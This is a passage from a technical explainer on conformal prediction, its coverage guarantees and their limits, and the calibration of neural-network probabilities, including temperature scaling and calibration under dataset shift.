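the share of examples, counting the new one, that fit at least as badly as the new one does. The prediction set contains every $y$ with $p^y > \alpha$. If three of 99 known examples fit worse than the new image does as a "7", then $p^y$ for "7" is 0.04. A 95% prediction set leaves out the 7, and a 97% set includes it.

These values can also accompany a single prediction. *Hedging predictions in machine learning*, a 2006 lecture, reports a confidence and a credibility for each digit image. Confidence is high when every other label fits badly, and credibility is high when the predicted label fits well. One image had a confidence above 95% but a credibility below 5%, which means that even the best label fitted badly, and the confidence alone would not have shown this.

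Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain that the original setting was a stream of cases in which each true answer arrives before the next prediction. The errors are then independent, even though the predictions draw on overlapping data, so in a long run of 95% prediction sets, about 95% contain the truth. The 95% is a property of the method before the data arrive, and Shafer and Vovk caution against reading it as the probability that a particular set contains the truth. Some sets are empty, for example, and an empty set cannot contain the truth.

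The 1998 paper noted that its argument used only exchangeability, and left open whether the stronger assumption of independence would achieve more. Vovk writes that Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman later showed that it can't achieve much more, because any method that is valid for independent data can be turned into a conformal one with little loss.

### Training the model only once

Full conformal prediction is expensive. Classifying 1,000 images of the ten digits takes 10,000 rounds of training, and a quantity such as blood pressure has infinitely many candidate values. Split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues credit to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues, trains the model once. It has four steps:

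1. Train a model on one part of the data, and choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, such as the size of the model's error.
2. Calculate the score of each of the $n$ examples in a calibration set that the model has never seen.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. The threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case $x$, keep every answer $y$ with $s(x,y) \le \hat{q}$.

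Suppose a model predicts systolic blood pressure and the score is the absolute error. A hospital has 99 calibration patients and wants 90% coverage. Then $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 14, the interval for a patient with a prediction of 130 is 116 to 144.

The proof of coverage is an argument about ranks. The hospital fixed the score before looking at the calibration patients, so if those patients and the new one are exchangeable, their 100 scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the new patient's score is equally likely to be the smallest of the 100, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The interval contains the true blood pressure when the new score is no greater than the 90th smallest calibration score, and this happens exactly when the new score is among the lowest 90 of all 100. The chance of that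 is 90 in 100. For any $n$ and $\alpha$ with $k \le n$,

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Rounding up adds less than 1 to the numerator, so coverage is also at most $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$. With 99 patients, this upper bound is 91% and the actual coverage is exactly 90%.

The lower bound on coverage still holds when scores are tied, but the upper bound can fail. For example, if a crude model gives every answer the same score, every answer meets the threshold and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore add the probability of a tie to the upper bound. Breaking ties at random avoids the problem.

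The "$n+1$" in the formula matters most when the calibration set is small. With ten patients and a 90% coverage target, the formula gives the 10th smallest error, which covers 91% on average. Without the "+1", it would give the 9th, which covers only 9/11, or 82%. With eight patients, the formula would need a 9th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the method has to return every possible answer.

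The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. If a bug made the model predict a blood pressure of zero for everyone, each error would be the patient's full blood pressure, and the 90th smallest might be 150. Every patient would then get the interval from −150 to 150, which has 90% coverage but is useless to a doctor.

A bad classifier also makes the prediction sets large. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) consider scores that are random noise. With ten possible diagnoses and 99 calibration patients, each diagnosis would have a 90% chance of entering the set, so the average set would contain nine of the ten. The sets' usefulness therefore depends largely on the score.

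Splitting the data has its own drawbacks. The model learns from fewer examples, which tends to make its predictions worse and the sets larger. The hospital must also keep the calibration patients out of every decision about the model. If it tries two models on the 99 patients and keeps the one with the smaller errors, the guarantee no longer holds. That model's errors may be small partly by luck, which would make the threshold too low for new patients.

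### Scores that adapt to difficulty

With the absolute error as the score, every patient gets an interval 28 points wide, however hard their blood pressure is to predict. To fix this, Papadopoulos and colleagues had already proposed in their 2002 paper dividing each error by an estimate of how much the outcome varies among similar patients. This makes the interval wider where the estimate is larger, but the interval is still symmetric around the prediction.

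Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes that restriction. Quantile regression trains a model to estimate particular percentiles of the outcome for each patient. For 90% coverage these are the 5th percentile, $\ell(x)$, and the 95th, $u(x)$. If both estimates were right, 90% of patients would fall between them, but the model may be wrong. The conformal step uses the score

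$$s(x,y) = \max\{\ell(x) - y,\; y - u(x)\}.$$

This score is positive when the true value lies outside the model's interval and negative when it lies inside. Outside the interval, the score equals the distance to the nearer end. The method then moves both ends outwards by the threshold $\hat{q}$.

Suppose the model gives a young patient the interval 108 to 124 and an elderly patient 120 to 170, and the threshold is 3. The final intervals are then 105 to 127 and 117 to 173. If the model's intervals had been too wide on the calibration patients, the threshold would have been negative and both intervals would have shrunk. Angelopoulos and Bates think this is often the best way to get intervals for a quantity, because quantile regression tends to have good coverage even before the correction.

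Classification has a similar problem. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the true class. A threshold of 0.8 then keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. If a patient's leading diagnosis has a probability of 96%, the set contains only that diagnosis. If another patient's diagnoses have probabilities of 35%, 25%, 18%, 16% and 6%, the set contains the first two, and by the model's probabilities it has only a 60% chance of including the true one. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this score gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often.

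Adaptive prediction sets use a different score. The method ranks the classes from most to least likely and adds up their probabilities until it reaches the true class:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{r} p_{(j)}(x),$$

where $p_{(j)}(x)$ is the $j$-th highest probability and $y$ is the $r$-th most likely class. If the second patient really has the third diagnosis on the list, the score is 35 + 25 + 18 = 78%. For a new patient, the method adds diagnoses in order of probability until their total reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 92%, the patient with a 96% diagnosis still gets a set of one, while the harder case gets four diagnoses with a total of 94%.

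If the model's probabilities were exactly right, calibration would be unnecessary, since one could add diagnoses until their probabilities totaled 90%. The calibration set corrects for probabilities that are wrong overall. It can't correct for a particular case being harder than the model's probabilities indicate, so neither this score nor the quantile score guarantees 90% coverage for each kind of patient.

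### The luck of the calibration set

As in the clinic example, the guarantee also averages over the draw of the calibration set. A 2012 paper listed on the website for Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer's book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* deals with this kind of limitation. According to its abstract, the split method had until then been known to control only the overall average.

For independent patients and continuous scores, the coverage from a particular calibration set follows a known distribution. Replace each calibration score with the share of all future patients who would score no higher. These shares behave like random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model. The hospital's actual coverage is the $k$-th smallest of them, and the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such numbers follows the distribution

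$$\text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

With 99 patients and $k = 90$, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 90% and its variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 / 101$, so its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets of this size give less than 90% coverage, and about 6% give less than 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the lower tail of this distribution determines how often a hospital draws a bad calibration set.

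This result requires more than exchangeability, and it does not carry over to full conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which the full method, given a large training set and continuous features, covers no future patients in roughly 10% of draws of the training data. The score is highly contrived, and they expect the prediction sets from practical scores often to do better. Still, the split version, which researchers adopted because it required less computation, is also more predictable than the full version.

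### Small calibration sets

Two papers from December 2025 argue that users have been too reassured by the guarantee holding for a calibration set of any size. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, trained a model to recognise nine types of tissue in images of the colon. They calibrated it many times at a 90% level, using a different small batch of images each time, and measured the resulting coverage. With ten images per batch, average coverage was above 90%, as guaranteed, but 19% of the batches gave coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared only with batches of 200 images.

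That 19% mostly reflects the small number of calibration images, not colon tissue. With ten images, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, so coverage falls below 85% when all ten come from the lowest 85% of scores. For any model with continuous scores, the chance of this is $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. The experiment therefore confirms known mathematics, and Kladny and colleagues are criticizing how people use it. They argue that the standard guarantee describes a clinic that recalibrates with fresh data before each round of patients, which they consider infeasible. A real clinic calibrates once and may then use a bad threshold for years.

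They recommend using larger calibration sets, giving guarantees that apply to the particular calibration set in use, and telling clinicians and regulators more clearly what a guarantee means. They also warn that guarantees for a particular calibration set are informative only when the set is large, and large sets are hard to collect where medical data are scarce.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in aeronautical engineering. Engineers train models to approximate slow simulations and want to know how large the errors are in each region of an aircraft. Even a big dataset may contain few examples from a given region. In a simulation with 100 calibration examples and a 90% coverage target, about 46% of the predictors had coverage below 90%, and about 10% had coverage below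 86%.

Their remedy is to choose a minimum coverage and a level of confidence, and then raise the threshold until

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{coverage} \ge \text{minimum}) \ge \text{confidence},$$

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. The Beta distribution gives the position of the threshold. Suppose the hospital with 99 patients wants to be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage. It must use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th, and its average coverage rises to 95%. The price is wider intervals for everyone. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe essentially the same adjustment as running the split method at a stricter level.

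Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues present their guarantee as useful for datasets of any size. It is more informative than an average, but it can't make up for having too little data. Even if the hospital uses the largest calibration error as its threshold, the chance that coverage falls below 90% is $0.9^n$ for $n$ calibration patients, which drops below 5% only at 29 patients. With ten patients, the hospital could promise at most 74% coverage with 95% confidence, unless it gave every patient an interval containing all possible values.

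## Why coverage cannot be guaranteed for every individual, 2012 to 2021

A larger calibration set makes the hospital less likely to get an unlucky threshold, but it doesn't provide the conditional coverage that the rare patients in the clinic example need. Two papers proved in 2012 that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every patient without assumptions about the data.

### A region nobody has sampled

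*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gave a proof. Later that year, *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) adapted it to cover both classification and numerical outcomes. The theorem assumes that a hospital has any finite number of past patients, drawn independently from the same population as the new one, and that its method achieves conditional coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ whatever that population looks like. It applies to patients whose exact combination of features has zero probability of recurring, as with measurements taken to unlimited decimal places.

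For almost every such patient, an interval for a numerical outcome must then be infinitely long with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In classification, each possible answer must be in the set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With ten diagnoses and 90% coverage, the set must contain at least nine diagnoses on average, which is no better than a set built from random noise. This is true in every population, even where diagnosis is easy.

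To see why, suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 patients, and consider a range of features so narrow that only one person in a million falls within it. The chance that the records include such a person is at most 0.1%. Suppose also that the method includes diagnosis D in only 80% of the sets it would give to people in that range. Now imagine a second population, identical to the first except that everyone in the range has D. The hospital's records would almost certainly look the same, so the method would still include D in at most 80.1% of the sets it gives to people in the range. Since all of them have D, the method's coverage for them is also at most 80.1%, which is short of 90%.

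A method whose guarantee holds in both populations must therefore include D about 90% of the time in the first population too, even if nobody in the range has D there. The same argument applies to every other diagnosis. For blood pressure, the readings in the second population are spread so widely that any interval of moderate length would miss most of them. Collecting more records doesn't help, because there is always a narrower range that probably contains none of them.

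The argument fails if feature values repeat. If the hospital records only sex and blood group, it can calibrate separately for each combination, and the prediction sets can be small if there are enough past patients with that combination. Real records are always rounded, so their values can repeat, but Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, notes that similar results hold whenever the features are "not too discrete".

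Another option is to make assumptions about the data. Vovk points to earlier work that achieves conditional coverage with useful sets by assuming a linear model with normally distributed errors. Other methods assume that outcomes change smoothly with the features, and these methods approach conditional coverage as the amount of data grows. Despite the theorem, existing sets may work well for individual patients. If the estimated percentiles in conformalized quantile regression are close to the truth, each patient's coverage will be close to 90%, but the hospital can't guarantee this from the data alone.

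### Coverage for every large group

A hospital might accept poor coverage for one person in a million if it could rule out poor coverage for a tenth of its patients. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani studied this weaker target in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. They ask for

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{for every group } G \text{ with } \mathbb{P}(X \in G) \ge \delta.$$

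Setting $\delta = 1$ gives marginal coverage, and requiring the condition for every $\delta$ above zero gives conditional coverage.

An easy way to meet this target is to run the ordinary method at the stricter level $1-\alpha\delta$, which is 99% when $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$. Out of 1,000 patients, about 10 will then get a prediction set that misses the true outcome. Even if all 10 belong to the same group of 100, that group still has 90% coverage.

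If the model's errors are normally distributed, raising coverage from 90% to 99% makes the interval 57% wider, so the 28-point blood-pressure interval grows to about 44 points. The hospital also needs at least 99 calibration patients to get a finite interval. Protecting groups as small as 1% of patients requires 99.9% coverage, which doubles the original width and takes at least 999 calibration patients.

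Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. When features have no repeated values, any method that meets the target in every population satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length of } C(X)] \;\ge\; \min_{0 \le c \le 1}\; \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\; L(1-c\alpha\delta),$$

where $L(q)$ is the shortest average length that gives marginal coverage $q$ to someone who knows the population exactly. With $c = 1$ the right-hand side is the length of the best 99% interval. Smaller values of $c$ correspond to giving most patients an even wider interval and a random few an empty set. For normal errors with the same spread for everyone, this trick doesn't help, and the minimum is the full 99% interval. In that population, a correctly centred 90% interval would already have covered every group at 90%. The hospital pays for the extra width anyway, because its records can't show that it lives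 in such a convenient population.

The bound is so severe because a "group" can be any collection of feature values, however scattered. Suppose a 90% interval misses the tenth of patients with the most unusual outcomes. Those outcomes may be due to chance, or patients with certain scattered feature values may always have them. If no two patients share the same features, the data would look the same in both cases. In the second case, these patients form a group that makes up 10% of the population and has zero coverage. To cover 90% of that group, the method can miss only a tenth of it, or 1% of all patients.

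### Groups fixed in advance

Few hospitals need to protect scattered groups that nobody could describe. If a hospital only needs to protect a short list of groups, such as the common and rare types of patient, it can calculate a separate threshold for each from that group's calibration patients alone. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter Piet Mondrian, whose canvases are divided into rectangles. The usual ranking argument applies within each group, so each gets at least 90% coverage.

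Vovk's version also lets the group depend on the true answer. He tested it on 4,601 spam and legitimate emails with a target error rate of 5%. With a single threshold, the prediction sets left out the true answer for 3.64% of legitimate emails and 9.06% of spam, averaged over eight random splits of the data. With a separate threshold for each type of email, the error rates were 5.10% and 5.15%. A mail provider could also set a different target for each type, since losing a legitimate email usually does more harm than letting spam through.

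The equal error rates hold only for the two groups Vovk chose, email and spam. With the single threshold, he also found an error rate of 6.70% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% for messages with many. Separate thresholds for email and spam do not guarantee equal error rates across that division, so the provider would also have to account for dollar signs when setting thresholds.

Each added attribute divides the calibration data further. If a hospital splits 1,000 calibration patients by sex, five age bands and ten diagnoses, the average group has ten patients. At a 90% target, the true coverage in a group of ten has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points across calibration sets. Any group with fewer than nine patients gets prediction sets that contain every possible answer. Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall below about 100 examples.

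Groups on the Mondrian list can't overlap, but a 30-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to "women", "under 40" and "people with diabetes". Barber and colleagues allow overlap by calculating a threshold for every sufficiently large group on the list and giving each patient the highest threshold among their groups. This can make the intervals very wide, and computing the thresholds may be impractical if the list is long.

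How long a list is too long depends on its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points such that, for every subset, some group on the list contains that subset and none of the other points. If each group consists of all patients within some distance of a given point, and the hospital takes 20 measurements, the VC dimension is 21. Barber and colleagues show that a version of their impossibility result for exchangeable data applies again once a closely related dimension reaches $2n+2$, or 2,002 for 1,000 patients. Their method comes close to the best intervals of its type if the VC dimension is small compared with $\delta n/\log n$, which is only about 14 for 1,000 calibration patients and $\delta = 0.1$.

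### From groups to weights

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, put marginal, group and conditional coverage on a single scale. They choose a class $\mathcal{W}$ of weight functions, each of which assigns a number $w(X)$ to a patient's features, and ask for

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[w(X)\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\bigr)\Bigr] = 0 \quad\text{for every } w \in \mathcal{W}.$$

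The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\}$ is 1 if the set $C(X)$ contains the true outcome $Y$ and 0 otherwise. At a 90% target, a patient contributes $0.1\,w(X)$ if the set contains $Y$ and $-0.9\,w(X)$ if it doesn't.

In the clinic example, the sets were right for all 900 common patients and wrong for all 100 rare ones. If every patient has weight 1, the total is $900 \times 0.1 - 100 \times 0.9 = 0$, and the clinic passes. If the rare patients have weight 1 and the others 0, the total is −90, and the clinic fails.

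| Weight functions in the class | What the condition guarantees |
|---|---|
| Constants | Marginal coverage |
| Group indicators (1 inside the group, 0 outside) and their combinations | Coverage within each group, even if groups overlap |
| All bounded functions | Conditional coverage, which is impossible without uninformative sets |

Duchi explains the last row with a weight of +1 wherever coverage is above the target and −1 wherever it is below. Overcoverage in one place then cannot cancel undercoverage in another, so the weighted average of the differences from the target is zero only if coverage equals the target almost everywhere. For the clinic, the weighted total is $900 \times 0.1 + 100 \times 0.9 = 180$.

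Classes such as all linear functions of age fall between these extremes. A weight proportional to age describes a clinic where the ratio of 60-year-olds to 30-year-olds has doubled. The condition then also guarantees coverage for that older mix of patients. Computer scientists had already used conditions of this type for predicted probabilities, under the name multiaccuracy.

To meet the condition, Gibbs and colleagues generalize split conformal prediction, which amounts to fitting a constant threshold to the calibration scores. For 90% coverage, the threshold minimizes a total penalty of 0.9 for each unit by which a score exceeds it and 0.1 for each unit by which a score falls below it, so about 90% of the scores lie below the threshold. They replace this constant with a threshold that depends on the features, chosen from the same class as the weights.

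The fitted threshold minimizes the loss, so adding a small multiple of any weight function $w(X)$ to it can't reduce the loss further. A small increase lowers the loss in proportion to $0.9\,w(X)$ for each patient whose score is above the threshold and raises it in proportion to $0.1\,w(X)$ for each patient below it. These effects must balance, apart from a few scores that lie exactly on the threshold, and this balance is the weight condition applied to the data. To extend it to a new patient, the method includes that patient in the fit with each candidate answer, as full conformal prediction does. Because the fit treats all patients alike, the balance also holds on average for the new patient.

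For a list of $m$ groups, overlapping or not, Gibbs and colleagues prove that coverage in each group $G$ is at least $1-\alpha$ and, for continuous scores, at most

$$1-\alpha+\frac{m}{(n+1)\,\mathbb{P}(X\in G)}.$$

With five groups, 999 calibration patients and a 90% target, a group that makes up 10% of patients has coverage between 90% and 95%. With 9,999 calibration patients, the upper limit is 90.5%. A randomized version of the method achieves exactly 90% coverage.

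The impossibility still applies if the class of threshold functions is too rich. A function with at least as many adjustable coefficients as there are patients can pass through every score, including any score the new patient might have, so the method never rules out any outcome. Gibbs and colleagues therefore penalize complicated threshold functions. Coverage can then differ from the target for some weights, but the method can estimate by how much.

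They tested their method by predicting violent crime rates in American communities from features such as income, age and racial make-up. They required exact coverage when weighting communities by their percentage of Black, White, Hispanic or Asian residents, and used a penalized class for the other features. Their method achieved 90% coverage under all four weightings and overall, while the ordinary split method achieved it only overall. According to the estimates, the new sets still covered older communities too rarely and high-income ones too often. The estimates closely matched test data at the two points where the researchers compared them.

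### Coverage for the calibration set in use

The guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues still holds on average over the random draw of the calibration set. In *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference* (2024), Areces, Cheng and colleagues object that a useless method can satisfy this kind of guarantee, for example the one that randomly outputs either every possible answer or none. They therefore measure the coverage error with the hospital's rule held fixed.

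By this measure, they prove that no method based on thresholding scores can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of weights. For $d$ separate groups, it equals the number of groups. Ignoring the constant, one group and 99 patients at a 90% target give an error of 3 percentage points, the same as the standard deviation for ordinary split conformal prediction. Ten groups need about ten times as many patients for the same precision. Weight functions allow groups to overlap, but they don't remove the need for data on each one.

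Duchi showed in 2025 that a simple method comes within logarithmic factors of this limit. The method fits the varying threshold once, on the calibration set alone, and then applies it to every new patient. Jung and colleagues had analyzed this method earlier under the assumption that the scores were smoothly distributed, but Duchi's lower bounds on coverage don't require that assumption. The bounds hold with high probability for the particular calibration set the hospital has drawn, and for all non-negative weights in the class at once.

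Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* compared the methods on images from 100 classes, using 10,000 calibration images and ten random ways of slicing the data. Coverage varied much more across slices with a single threshold than with either varying threshold. The simple varying-threshold method ran about 8,000 times faster than the one from Gibbs and colleagues, but its overall coverage was slightly below the 90% target, while theirs was slightly above.

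The shortfall grows when the class of weights is large relative to the amount of calibration data. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, the simple method covered noticeably too few cases when there was one coefficient for every 10 or 20 calibration examples. For a single threshold, the "+1" in the split conformal formula corrects this kind of bias. Duchi leaves open how to correct it for a varying threshold without losing speed.

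### Conditioning on the prediction

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PICPIs*, avoid the unsampled regions by grouping patients by the model's prediction instead of their features. For a yes-or-no outcome, they look for intervals $I$ of predicted probabilities that satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y = 1 \mid p(X) \in I\bigr) \in I.$$

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of a complication at 23%, and the method reports an interval of 20% to 30%. The method guarantees that among all patients with predictions in that interval, between 20% and 30% will have the complication. This is closer to calibration than to coverage, since the interval contains the group's complication rate, not an individual patient's outcome.

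A prediction is a number between 0 and 1, so a fairly short list of intervals can include every possible prediction. The method checks each interval against the calibration data and keeps it only if the observed frequency lies inside it by a safety margin, which is larger when fewer calibration patients have predictions in that interval. Yang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all the intervals kept are valid, whatever the distribution of the data.

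If the endpoints are multiples of 10% and the hospital wants 95% confidence in the whole list, an interval containing 1,000 calibration patients must be at least 40 percentage points wide. With 10,000 patients, 20 points can be enough. If the model's predictions are spread across the whole range from 0 to 1, the widths shrink roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$ as the calibration set size $n$ grows, down to a limit set by the model's error.

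The guarantee still holds only on average across people who receive similar predictions. The clinic that told every patient their risk was 20% could truthfully report an interval of 10% to 30%, even if no patient's true risk was in that range.

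## Overconfident neural networks and the measurement of calibration since 2017

Most practitioners repair a model's probabilities with something simpler than these methods, and they get no guarantee with it. After training, they fit a correction to a calibration set. John Platt proposed one in 1999 for support-vector machines, whose lack of usable confidence had also prompted the first work on conformal prediction. Platt scaling turns the machine's score $z$ into a probability

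$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the outcomes in the calibration set. Isotonic regression, which Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan applied to the problem in 2002, drops this S-shaped curve and requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises. If 40% of the cases with a score of 0.6 turn out positive but only 30% of an equal number with a score of 0.7, both groups get 35%.

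In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no questions, so they seemed not to need correction.

### The networks of 2017

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that neural networks were no longer well calibrated. They tested networks on six image datasets and four document datasets, and calibration errors were typically between 4 and 10 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of a 1990s design had a calibration error of about 5 points. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.5 points and its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

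One possible explanation for this overconfidence is the training loss. Networks usually learn by minimizing the log loss, which is $-\log$ of the probability given to the right answer. This is a proper scoring rule, so predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss on new data. But a large network can classify nearly every training image correctly, and after that the training loss can still fall if confidence rises. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 90% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. In one training run, the log loss on test images got worse in the late stages, but the share of misclassified images fell from 29% to 27%, which gave anyone who cared mainly about accuracy a reason to keep training.

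Guo and colleagues also found larger calibration errors in deeper and wider networks, in networks with batch normalization (a technique that rescales the signals between layers) and in networks with little weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). They avoided claiming that any of these caused the larger errors.

### One number to correct the confidence

Their remedy was temperature scaling. A classifier computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for each possible answer, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same positive number $T$:

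$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. The user picks the $T$ that minimizes log loss on the calibration set.

Suppose the logits for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 4, 2 and 1. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. At $T=2$ the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. Dividing the logits by a positive number never changes their order, so "cat" still comes first and the model's accuracy stays the same.

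The table gives some of the calibration errors that Guo and colleagues measured, in percentage points.

| Network and dataset | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 4.85 | 2.35 | 2.02 |
| 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 16.53 | 4.99 | 1.26 |
| 152 layers, ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 5.48 | 4.77 | 1.86 |
| 3 layers, 20 News (news articles) | 8.02 | 5.52 | 4.11 |
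| 3 layers, Reuters (news articles) | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.91 |

More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, for example, replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant. With 100 classes, it must fit 10,100 numbers, and the CIFAR-100 calibration set had only 5,000 images. Matrix scaling raised the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5 to 25.5 points. Most of the miscalibration was apparently general overconfidence, which can be corrected by fitting a single number.

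*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) points out that temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $b=0$ when there are only two possible answers. It still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction to apply after training.

### Newer image models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models and found no general trend for better networks to be more overconfident, although the 2017 results had suggested one. Some of the newest families were more accurate and better calibrated than the 2017 networks. The best included vision transformers, which don't use convolutions (small filters that slide across the image).

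Minderer and colleagues suspected that the architecture explained the difference. More pretraining data didn't explain it. When they increased one model's pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images, its error after temperature scaling stayed at 1.85 points.

They also asked how much these differences matter when a model can decline to answer, for example by referring a scan to a doctor. They compared a model whose classification error was 8 percentage points lower with one whose calibration error was 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had the lower overall loss unless more than about 70% of cases were referred. Losses in practice may differ, but it is easy to overestimate the importance of a one-point difference in calibration error.

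In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three older and three newer designs on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, classified 86.2% of images correctly but had a calibration error of 9.4 points. An older vision transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an error of 3.8 points. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 1.6 and 2.1 points, respectively, so ConvNeXt then had both higher accuracy and lower calibration error. Hekler and colleagues didn't establish the cause of the underconfidence, which could be the architecture, the pretraining or the training techniques.

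ImageNet may also be a poor guide to harder tasks. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that standard image datasets contain almost no real ambiguity, so even uncorrected models do well on most measures. On four medical image datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. On three of the four datasets, corrections applied after training helped less than they had on ImageNet.

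### When the images change

A temperature fitted to clear images may not suit blurred ones. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to test images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. Across the 80 distorted versions of the test set, the median calibration error was 12.7 percentage points for an ordinary network and 4.9 after temperature scaling. But the temperature-scaled network still had an error of 18 points or more on a quarter of the versions.

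Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of ten separately trained networks worked better. The ensemble's median error was 3.7 points, and its upper quartile was 11 points instead of 18. Five networks gave most of the benefit. On altered data about online advertisements, however, the ensemble's median error was no lower than an ordinary network's, and temperature scaling raised the error from 9.7 to 11.3 points.

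An underconfident model's calibration error can shrink when images are altered, because distortion usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%, and blur reduces these figures to 74% and 71%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 3, although the model has become less accurate. If temperature scaling had already removed the underconfidence, the same blur would have made the model overconfident. Hekler and colleagues report this pattern. For EVA, one of the newer models, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 3.4 points on the most heavily distorted images. On altered skin images, however, calibration error rose as accuracy fell, even for the newer designs.

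In the broadest recent test, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and measured their calibration under changes that occur in practice, such as new scanners, hospitals and countries. Models adapted from foundation models, which are trained on very large general datasets, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Averaging the predictions of several models in an ensemble also helped, especially when each model was calibrated first. For a single model, adding a few unrelated images, such as pictures of textures, to the calibration set helped most. But methods that improved calibration on changed data often worsened it on familiar data.

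### Errors that bins hide and errors they create

All these calibration errors depend on the choice of bins. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with 65% confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 with 75% confidence, of which 65 are right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 10 points in both groups. A single bin from 60% to 80% has an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 70%, so the measured error is zero. If the bin is split at 70%, the measured error is 10 points.

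Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning never overestimates the true calibration error when data are unlimited. They applied Platt scaling to an ImageNet model and measured a version of the error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The error was about 2 points with 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, and at least twice that with more bins. They concluded that models corrected by Platt or temperature scaling are less well calibrated than researchers had reported.

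Using more bins does not solve the problem either. These corrections can output any probability between 0 and 1, so a given value may never occur twice, making it impossible to observe how often events with exactly that forecast happen. Kumar and colleagues show that, for any choice of bins, a model can have a binned calibration error of zero and a true calibration error of 49 percentage points.

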